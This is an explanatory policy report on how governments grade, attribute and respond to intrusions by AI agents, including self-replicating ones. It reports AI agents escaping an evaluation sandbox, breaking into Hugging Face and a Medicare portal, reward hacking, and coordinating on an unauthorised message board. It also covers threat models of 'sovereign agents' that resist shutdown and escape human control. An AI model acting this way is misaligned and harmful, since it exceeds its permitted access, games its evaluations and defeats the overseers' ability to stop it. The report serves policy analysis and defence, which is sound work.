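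On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again to the parliamentary committee on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the committee that it was currently up to them whether to notify anyone of a breach by their agents, and both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

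The police played almost no part. Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. In November the force said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

ASD's annual report, published on 27 October, mostly concerned criminals and foreign states, but it also warned of new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. This wording covers an agent that does harm without anyone ordering an attack.

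#### What the rapid review recommended

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. It did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Yet the intrusion went unnoticed until the agent's developer reported it, and without the findings the public still has no official explanation of why the portal's defenders missed it.

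The review was not independent either. According to Bot Mutiny, the Prime Minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including ASD and Services Australia, which had both handled the incident. The reviewers therefore had access to people who knew what had happened, but the two agencies were also assessing their own performance.

Some recommendations address the delays directly, such as giving agencies clearer instructions on when to report and escalate incidents, according to HeadTopics. EconoTimes lists AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. The bodies responsible for national crisis plans are to consider how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover and to report by the end of 2026. This last measure comes closest to preparing for a self-replicating AI, because it has planners consider emergencies that have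 not yet happened.

The measures aimed at AI companies are not yet settled. Albanese told reporters that the review's recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the written recommendation is that the government "consider" it, with no start date. The review also recommends that officials examine new criminal offences. Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to put the necessary legislation to parliament in 2027. Until then, a company in OpenAI's position will have no new duty to report an intrusion sooner.

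### The Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike in the Medicare case, the victim of the Hugging Face attack knew about it before the developer did. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

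The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. ITPro reports that they escaped the sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them isolated, and got into Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems behind its service. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

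METR was counting agents within OpenAI's evaluation that had found a way to communicate, and its count does not imply that any of them had copied themselves. Because the agents belonged to OpenAI, the company could begin to contain them once it recognised them, without asking the owners of hundreds of hijacked machines for help.

Government scrutiny came afterwards and consisted mostly of questions. US law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Two House Democrats, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether the company knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said on X that it had refused to answer. When Fortune reported this on 7 September, OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for almost four weeks. It emailed Australia on 10 September. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that month, Axios reported.

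The European Union had a legal basis for asking sooner, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked and used as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not check whether the EU's reporting duty had produced a faster warning than Australia received without such a duty.

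### Contacts with US government sites

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. Agents contacted the sites of the Education Department, the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In another set of incidents, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The agencies concluded that several of these episodes were not breaches.

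That conclusion is plausible, because an agent can misuse a public website without breaking into it. The agent at the Medicare portal bypassed a restriction, but one that only opens a public page or begins a form, as anyone may, has not necessarily done so. Unwanted applications can still waste officials' time, yet rules on unauthorised access may not cover them. An agency that counts only breaches could also miss a pattern of agents testing what they can do.

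| Case | Who noticed | Who was told, and after how long | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | Services Australia after 83 days; the Prime Minister's office after 92 | Took the portal offline, set up a taskforce, reviewed its procedures and planned legislation for 2027 |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved | The public, three days after the attack ended | Members of Congress questioned OpenAI, and a senator opened an inquiry |
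| German wiki | Not publicly established | The European Commission, on a date it would not give | The Commission confirmed that it had received a report |
| US government sites | OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity | The public, in September, after contacts over the summer | Agencies assessed the contacts and found that several incidents were not breaches |

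## When does a software incident become a national-security matter?

A software incident becomes a national-security matter when officials judge that it threatens the state, its essential services or large numbers of people. They judge this by the incident's effects, the systems it has reached and who is probably behind it. Services Australia's "low" rating for the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal is consistent with this approach, since the portal held aggregate figures and no patient records. The American, British and Australian grading schemes predate the spread of AI agents and have no grade for AI, so whether the software is an AI makes no formal difference. But officials may still give a higher grade to an AI that can copy itself, because they would expect it to do more harm.

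### How three governments grade an incident

The American scheme comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Barack Obama signed in July 2016. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or data. The definition does not require an attacker, so an AI agent that breaks into a server while pursuing a harmless task can cause a cyber incident.

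A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to the national security interests, foreign relations or economy of the United States, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety of its people. A group of related incidents also qualifies if together they are likely to cause such harm, so fifty minor infections by the same self-replicating AI could qualify even if no single one did.

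The government published a severity scale alongside the directive.

| Level | Name | Likely consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of importance, or the report is unsubstantiated |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one or more of these |
| 3 | High | Likely to affect them demonstrably |
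| 4 | Severe | Likely to affect them significantly |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or people's lives |

Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant and trigger a coordinated federal response.

Responders often have to estimate these consequences from very little evidence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, scores incidents from 0 to 100 to help with this. Analysts consider the damage to services and information, the difficulty of recovery, and where on the network the activity is. Activity on a public web server scores lower than activity on equipment that keeps an industrial plant safe. Analysts also assess the skill and intentions of whoever is responsible. They could judge a rogue agent's skill from its actions, but its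 intentions would be much harder to judge, because the agent might be doing serious damage in pursuit of a harmless goal.

Presidential directives stay in effect until a president revokes or replaces them. Directive 41 outlasted the two administrations after Obama's, and CISA still relied on it in December 2024, when it published a draft update to the national plan for responding to cyber incidents.

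Britain's scale runs in the opposite direction, from Category 6 to Category 1, the most serious. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, introduced it with the police in 2018. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, covers attacks that cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 2 covers attacks that seriously affect central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. Category 3 covers attacks that seriously affect a large organisation or local government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. The lower categories cover smaller organisations, individuals and early signs of hostile activity.

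The NCSC still used this scale in its October 2025 annual review. Over twelve months it had handled 204 incidents in the top three categories, about four a week, including 18 in Category 2. British officials therefore routinely treat incidents as nationally significant, and a self-replicating AI would not need to cause an unprecedented disaster to qualify.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also sorts incidents into six categories, with Category 1 the most severe. It bases the category on the severity of the effect, the extent of the compromise and the importance of the organisation affected, and still used these categories in its October 2025 threat report. Of the three schemes, Australia's accounts for replication most directly, because each newly infected machine adds to the extent of the compromise.

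All of these schemes grade events, so officials cannot use them until something has happened. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before there is any incident to report, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* He proposes that developers notify a regulator confidentially before such a release. A government that relied only on these schemes could not grade a newly published open-weight model capable of replicating itself, even if its own testers considered the model dangerous.

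### What counts as a "national security system"

US law defines a "national security system" by its use or the classified information it holds, not by how serious an incident is. The term covers systems that a federal agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, commanding military forces, or weapons. It also covers other systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions, except for routine business systems such as payroll. Systems that the government protects at all times because they hold classified information are included too.

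The category determines which agency can give orders. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, for example to disconnect a vulnerable product, but this power does not extend to national security systems. A 1990 directive made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the "National Manager" for those systems. In January 2022 President Joe Biden signed a memorandum that required agencies to report known or suspected compromises of these systems to the NSA and allowed the NSA to issue its own binding directives.

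The results can seem odd. Tampering with a water utility's control system could kill people, but it is not a national security system because no federal agency owns or uses it. A small classified network that stores old intelligence reports is one, even if an intrusion there would put nobody in immediate danger.

A self-replicating AI could easily spread to both sides of this boundary. If copies appeared on a civilian agency's email server and on a classified network, CISA would have authority over the first and the NSA over the second. Each would see only part of the outbreak unless they shared information. Biden's memorandum provides for the two agencies to share their directives, but classification might still prevent CISA from giving technical details to a private company with the same infection.

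### One process in four places

Suppose responders find the same self-copying process in four places. In each place, it has started a working copy on at least one neighbouring machine, it has not damaged anything so far, and nobody knows who released it. No government has published a grade for such an incident, so the grades below are estimates based on the wording of the schemes. The Australian grades are only approximate because ASD weighs several factors together.

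| Where the process is | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statistics portal | Level 1, or 2 if the portal is linked to other systems | Category 5, or 3 if it poses a considerable risk to central government | Lower half of the scale |
| Agency's office network | Level 2, or 3 if copies reach other agencies | Category 3 | Middle of the scale |
| Water utility's control system | Level 3, or up to 5 if lives are in imminent danger | Category 3, or higher once the supply suffers | Upper half of the scale |
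| Classified network | Level 3 or 4 | Category 2 | At or near the top |

On the statistics portal, the process can reach little that is not already public. Responders can take the portal offline without depriving anyone of an essential service. A low grade would be wrong, however, if the portal shared passwords with more important systems or if responders could not tell where the copies had gone.

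An office network holds staff emails, personnel files and the credentials of people who can log in elsewhere. Many agencies exchange documents and trust one another's accounts, so the process would have several ways to spread from one agency to another. Under the American scheme, the outbreak would probably be classed as significant around the time officials found copies in a second or third agency.

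At the water utility, the process has reached equipment that can open valves and set chemical doses. An agent learns about its surroundings partly by issuing commands and reading the results, so it could harm people by trying the wrong command. The estimate of level 3 reflects this risk, even though the water is still safe. If operators lost control of water treatment and had no manual alternative, officials could justify level 5 by the danger to life alone.

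Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so finding a copy of the AI on one would suggest that someone had carried it there on a removable drive or that a supplier had been compromised. In one precedent, a worm later known as agent.btz spread from an infected flash drive through classified and unclassified US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever in a 2010 article for *Foreign Affairs*. Although the worm had not destroyed any weapons or cut off any services, it alarmed the Pentagon because it had apparently given a foreign intelligence agency a position from which to steal military plans.

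The American estimates range from level 1 to level 5, even though the process is identical in all four places. The differences are due entirely to each incident's location and possible effects.

### Why replication raises the grade

The estimates assume that responders know where the process is running. They often would not know this with a self-replicating AI, so officials would have to grade an incident whose extent they could only guess.

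US officials have had to classify an incident before they knew who all the victims were. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the White House later said that the intruders had gone on to compromise about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies. Officials declared a significant cyber incident in December 2020, while they were still working out which organizations those were. They could at least start from SolarWinds' customer records, but they would have no such list for a self-replicating AI that chose its own targets.

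Officials would also have no single way to shut the agent down, unless it depended on a hosted model. CISA's scoring system already accounts for how hard it is to recover from an incident, so analysts could raise the score for this reason without a new rule for AI.

Speed is harder to judge. Palisade's test agent spread within hours, whereas a model on Anthropic's television boxes would have needed days. A fast outbreak could spread from a statistics portal to an essential service before officials met again. A slow one would give them more time only if someone noticed it.

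A government can try to deter a foreign state or a criminal gang by threatening sanctions or prosecution, and it can negotiate with people who want money. Neither approach has an obvious equivalent for software that nobody controls. Even if one copy of an agent accepted an offer, officials could not make the other copies keep to it.

A self-replicating AI could look much like a hostile state's intrusion, and might be one. According to Just Security, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets worldwide. The agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. People chose the targets, but a defender watching the network would mostly have seen the agent's work.

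The US Army wants self-replicating agents of its own. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which Sam Biddle uncovered for The Intercept. In one scenario officials presented to potential contractors, an agent starts on a laptop, finds other targets on the network and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. The agents are supposed to contact the Army as little as possible and erase themselves when finished. It is not known whether anyone has built a working version.

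If such an agent worked as planned, its victim would find self-copying software with no visible connection to an operator. The victim's government could not safely assume that a laboratory had made a mistake, so it would have good reason to give the incident a high grade at first and lower it if a developer came forward with convincing records. Experts told The Intercept that the Army's agents might also pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on their way to a target. That could make the utility part of a military operation.

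### From persistent agents to "sovereign agents"

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed treating the most independent AI agents as a separate security threat. In a report that drew press attention in early November 2026, the AI policy researcher Ben Hayum distinguishes "persistent agents" from "sovereign agents", which would pursue their own survival indefinitely, without human supervision. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises the distinction as agents that go rogue on a task versus "agents that never stop". Hayum places the agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the persistent group, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*.

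A persistent agent also operates outside human control, but its goal is finite. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well in an evaluation, and the intrusion served no purpose after the evaluation ended. Officials who understood the goal could predict roughly what such an agent would do next and when it might stop. They could not predict when a sovereign agent might stop.

Hayum identifies three ways an agent might become sovereign. Somebody might instruct it to survive, it might receive a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, or it might conclude that surviving is the best way to complete its task. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains the third without assuming that the agent is conscious. An agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its money, computing power, credentials and copies, because losing them would make the objective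 harder to achieve.

These routes blur the distinction between persistent and sovereign agents. An agent with a very long task could start as a persistent agent and gradually come to behave like a sovereign one, without any change in its activity on an infected server. A responder would probably have to read the agent's instructions and notes to tell which kind it was. CNAS's categories are therefore more useful for planning than for grading an incident in its first hours.

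*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) describes the categories in more detail, but it is a blog post written by an AI agent and so a weak authority for their exact content. It defines an agent as minimally sovereign if it can keep its own model and computing power running and can revise its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, build up a distributed population, coordinate other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Under this definition, an agent could be sovereign without replicating, for example by running on one rented server and paying the bill. A self-replicating AI with a fixed goal would be persistent but not sovereign.

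The report's main example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have created an AI that could earn what it needs to exist, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were limited then but have advanced considerably since. Conway is good evidence that some people want to build such agents and will say so publicly, but the developers' claim is much weaker evidence that an agent has already supported itself for long.

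Hayum warns that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, nobody would be able to shut them down. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that he expects the resulting loss of human control to be irreversible. Agents of several kinds could then remain in society permanently, perhaps attacking infrastructure or training more capable successors. This projection depends on agents overcoming the obstacles that Anthropic's and Palisade's experiments removed. Even so, a security agency might want to act before an outbreak has done much damage, because action might no longer be possible once the damage was obvious.

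#### What CNAS recommends

CNAS's eight recommendations include asking developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents and to build secure environments to study them in. Hermes adds that developers should cover these agents in their safety frameworks and that lawmakers should require transparency and incident reporting. Testing for sovereign agents would give officials something to compare a real incident with, which they currently lack.

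Hayum also wants new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity, payments and other points where agents need services from the rest of society. These measures would work best against agents that rent servers, because renting requires an account and money, while running on hijacked television boxes requires neither.

Other recommendations include a public-private working group and a US-led international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. According to Hermes, the group would be patterned on the coalition of companies and researchers that fought the Conficker worm in 2009. Limits on new releases could keep more capable weights out of circulation, but they would not affect weights that people had already downloaded. CNAS also wants anyone who releases a sovereign agent to be liable for the harm it causes, which would require investigators to find whoever released it.

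### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that existing definitions of loss of control differed too much for officials to act on (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). One definition, in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Wording that broad might require officials to treat a very minor malfunction as a loss of control.

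The researchers feared that vague definitions would encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor events and make real warnings harder to recognise. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them on a graph according to severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both. From this they derived three degrees:

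- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is directly connected to national security. Stix and colleagues based it on the economic threshold US agencies used for national-level events in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a government study of the most serious hazards facing the country. They stress that none of their boundaries is exact.

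On this scale, the Medicare intrusion was a deviation, because the agency could end any risk to the portal by taking it offline. A self-replicating AI that shut down water supplies in several cities would be a bounded loss of control if engineers could eventually remove it.

The scale works less well for two of the cases that would worry a security agency most. An agent that quietly copied files from a classified network might cause almost no measurable economic damage, but could still be rated level 3 or 4 under the American scheme. A slow replicator on millions of cheap devices might do little harm but be nearly impossible to remove, which would make it too persistent for a deviation and not destructive enough for either of the other degrees. CNAS's permanent population of agents is similarly hard to classify, since nobody could remove it but it would not necessarily cause human extinction.

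Officials could solve this by recording severity and persistence separately instead of using the three labels. Ministers who saw a low score for severity and a high one for persistence would know that they did not face an emergency today but might have no good options later. The existing national schemes mostly combine both into one grade, so ministers could easily miss this warning.

### What security practitioners think

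The Institute for Security and Technology asked more than a hundred US national-security practitioners, including policymakers, military planners and technical experts, for their views on advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., September 2026) reports the results. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. They named speed of response as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats.

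In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the practitioners who responded could not agree on what form a loss of control would take, or whether it "would even be visible before it mattered". This is a serious problem for any scheme that grades visible events. If a loss of control is not visible early enough, the first incident to receive a high grade might come too late for a response to work.

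There was more agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Without one, officials trying to grade an outbreak would have to rely heavily on the developer's account of what its model could do. Australian ministers similarly relied on OpenAI's first assurance about credentials, which turned out to be wrong.

The survey is useful evidence of opinion among people who would advise on such a decision, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. The institute ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter controls on advanced AI. The questions were also about advanced AI in general, including weapons and intelligence analysis, so a respondent who considers the overall risk too high might still grade a particular rogue agent as a minor incident.

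### The case against a security label

Many specialists put the incidents of 2026 in a different category, either as product failures, in which a company built a faulty system and tested it carelessly, or as ordinary intrusions that happened to involve AI. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe a capital that could barely agree in September on whether there was anything to worry about, and note that many computer scientists consider the warnings exaggerated.

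Considerable evidence supports this view. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions both involved unreleased OpenAI models, and the company could stop its own agents. OpenAI attributed much of the behaviour at Hugging Face to "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* therefore warns against reading human motives into the agents. A company can respond to reward hacking by changing how it trains and isolates its models, without help from an intelligence agency.

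But according to the same article, the technical explanation is more troubling in some ways, because an agent can then deceive people without malice. An incident classed as a product failure can still do harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. There was no attacker, yet British and Australian officials held emergency meetings. Although the cause determined who had to repair the fault, the urgency of the government response depended on the effects.

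The objection that a security label brings secrecy is harder to answer. Internet providers, small utilities, foreign researchers and the owners of infected devices could all help contain a self-replicating AI, but most of them have no security clearance. If an agency classified the description of the agent's files or behaviour, they could not search for it. Secrecy can also protect officials from criticism. Australia's review of the Medicare case found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update, but the public still has no official explanation of why the portal's defenders missed the intrusion. A government can limit this damage by classifying only what would reveal its intelligence sources and releasing the technical signs of infection.

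Officials can also overreact. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody reported a way around their safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the order used export-control powers and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Biometric Update reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days and raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed.

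The directive responded to possible misuse of the models, not an outbreak, but it shows that a measure aimed at one group can affect many people outside it. Security researchers may have been among the customers who lost access, and in a real outbreak some of them might need those models to analyse the agent. Such an order can at least work against a hosted model, because the developer controls the servers. If the agent ran on open weights, the government could disrupt legitimate users just as much without stopping any copy of the agent.

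## What changes when nobody knows who is behind an intrusion?

A government that does not know who is behind an intrusion can still protect its systems, but it cannot safely choose between retaliating against a state, pursuing criminals and asking a rival power for help. Participants in RAND's 2025 crisis exercises wanted a different response for each possible culprit, and thought some responses would rule out others. AI agents add to the uncertainty because spies and criminals can use the same ones, an agent chooses many of its own methods, and a self-replicating AI might have nobody behind it.

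### How investigators identify an intruder

Attribution is the judgement of who, or what, carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Investigators compare the servers, tools and targets with those of groups they know. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages. One clue is rarely enough, because an intruder can rent a server in another country or copy somebody else's code. In 2018, for example, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that imitated the code of North Korean hackers.

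In October 2026 somebody used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to a group with links to China that it calls Vapor Panda. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike found a connection between the group's infrastructure and the server that directed the agents. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence companies and semiconductor makers, which interest intelligence services more than they do ordinary thieves.

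CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts in which the human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a directory exported from that body's mail server in 2022. The file is a clue to the operator's identity, because few groups are likely to have it.

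Kaspersky, another security company, had less evidence when it investigated a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers wrote comments in Chinese in their scripts, used a Chinese online service and mostly restarted their control server during business hours. Kaspersky concluded that the operator spoke Chinese, but did not name a group. A Chinese speaker could be working for the state, for a criminal gang or alone.

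Attribution can also take months. The SolarWinds intrusion became public in December 2020, and the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Early suspicions can be wrong. In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker.

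### Why AI agents make the clues less reliable

Vapor Panda's agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework released in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, a planner splits it into tasks, and agents carry them out with whichever AI model the user has connected. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer who denies responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX. Li withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

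Many different people have used ARTEX, an AI hacking framework. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT company, to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with China. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China probably attacked several South Korean financial institutions, and that Google has seen extortion gangs use the framework. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. The framework leaves recognisable traces, such as folder and account names containing "artx", but these don't show who used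 it.

Investigators also recognise groups by their habits, such as the order in which they take certain steps. Because an agent chooses its own commands, investigators may learn more from its behaviour about the model and the network than about the person who set the goal. Vapor Panda's agents tried another route when one failed. In June a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that in another suspected Chinese operation, an agent switched between hacking tools based on its own reasoning.

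Analysts often record an intruder's habits with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Anthropic points out that the catalogue does not yet cover an AI agent's autonomous decisions, such as a change of plan during an attack. In the espionage campaign the company disrupted in 2025, the attackers used about the same number of techniques as far less dangerous groups. They stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques, which a list of techniques would not show.

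Investigators can trace payments to find a suspect, but the trail leads to another victim when an attacker charges the bills to someone else. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents in a scheme that used stolen keys to pay for AI models, which then searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon attributed the activity to several separate groups with links to China, but with only moderate confidence. Investigators would face the same problem with a self-replicating AI on hijacked computers, because the computers would also belong to victims.

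The provider of a hosted model may have better evidence than any government. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but independent agencies had not confirmed this when Fox Business reported it in *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the group. Outsiders could not easily check, because Anthropic held the records of the attackers' accounts.

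The choice of target can also mislead investigators. An analyst who saw only the traces of the Medicare intrusion could reasonably have suspected espionage, although OpenAI's agent was trying to answer a research question.

Much of the evidence about Vapor Panda and the operator in Kaspersky's case came from signs of human involvement, including instructions in Chinese and server restarts during business hours. A rogue agent might leave no such signs, but neither would a careful enough spy or the self-erasing agents that the US Army wants.

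A captured copy could make up for some of the missing evidence. A self-replicating AI has to keep its instructions and notes somewhere, and investigators might learn from them what the agent was trying to do. If the copy carries its own weights, investigators can compare them with published models, which might reveal which company trained the model. But if the model was an open-weight one, knowing who trained it would not reveal who released the agent.

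### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people with government and policy experience dealt with this uncertainty. RAND ran the same scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, but participants were to assume that technology and world politics had changed little.

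| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

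Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials. Eleven of them took part in the fourth run, which included no analysts, and only one took part in the third run.

At the start of the scenario, a massive cyberattack on the United States has disrupted autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks, and 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Participants have to advise the president although nobody has identified the attacker.

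The second turn is set a week later. Participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through digital systems worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

#### Different culprits, incompatible responses

In all four runs, participants discussed who was most likely responsible, and their advice depended on the answer. They considered an attack by China an act of war that would call for a forceful response to stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They might need a broad international coalition against terrorists, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought Washington would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

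The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI are easier to reconcile, since both involve working with Beijing, so it matters most whether China is responsible. If Washington mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, it could start a war with a government whose help it needed, while the agents kept spreading. The opposite mistake might lead it to give China details of American defences.

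An intrusion might not fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, a state could deliberately release an agent and then lose control of it. Participants wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, which would also affect a state's legal responsibility. Learning that uncontrolled agents had carried out the attack did not answer either question.

Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* similarly warns that an autonomous cyber operation could spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, and cause a crisis between nuclear powers before anyone had time to explain.

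#### What participants wanted whoever was responsible

Participants looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever had carried out the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But even these measures can do harm; isolating a data centre, for example, cuts off its legitimate customers. Participants acknowledged that they did not know enough about the social and economic side effects of emergency action.

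They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. To switch off particular machines, officials would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate them.

The most important capability missing for attribution was rapid analysis of AI models. Participants wanted to capture copies of the agents, find out where they came from and work out how to counter them. But they noted that most AI specialists work in the private sector, and that the government would depend on network owners for information about the agents' behaviour.

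In the second turn, participants also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to communicate. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

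#### What four runs cannot show

All four groups played nearly the same script, in which a rogue AI was always responsible. No group learned in the second turn that China was behind the intrusion, so the exercise cannot show how officials would react to learning that they had cooperated with the attacker. The script also revealed the culprit after a week, while the US government took four months to formally blame Russia for SolarWinds.

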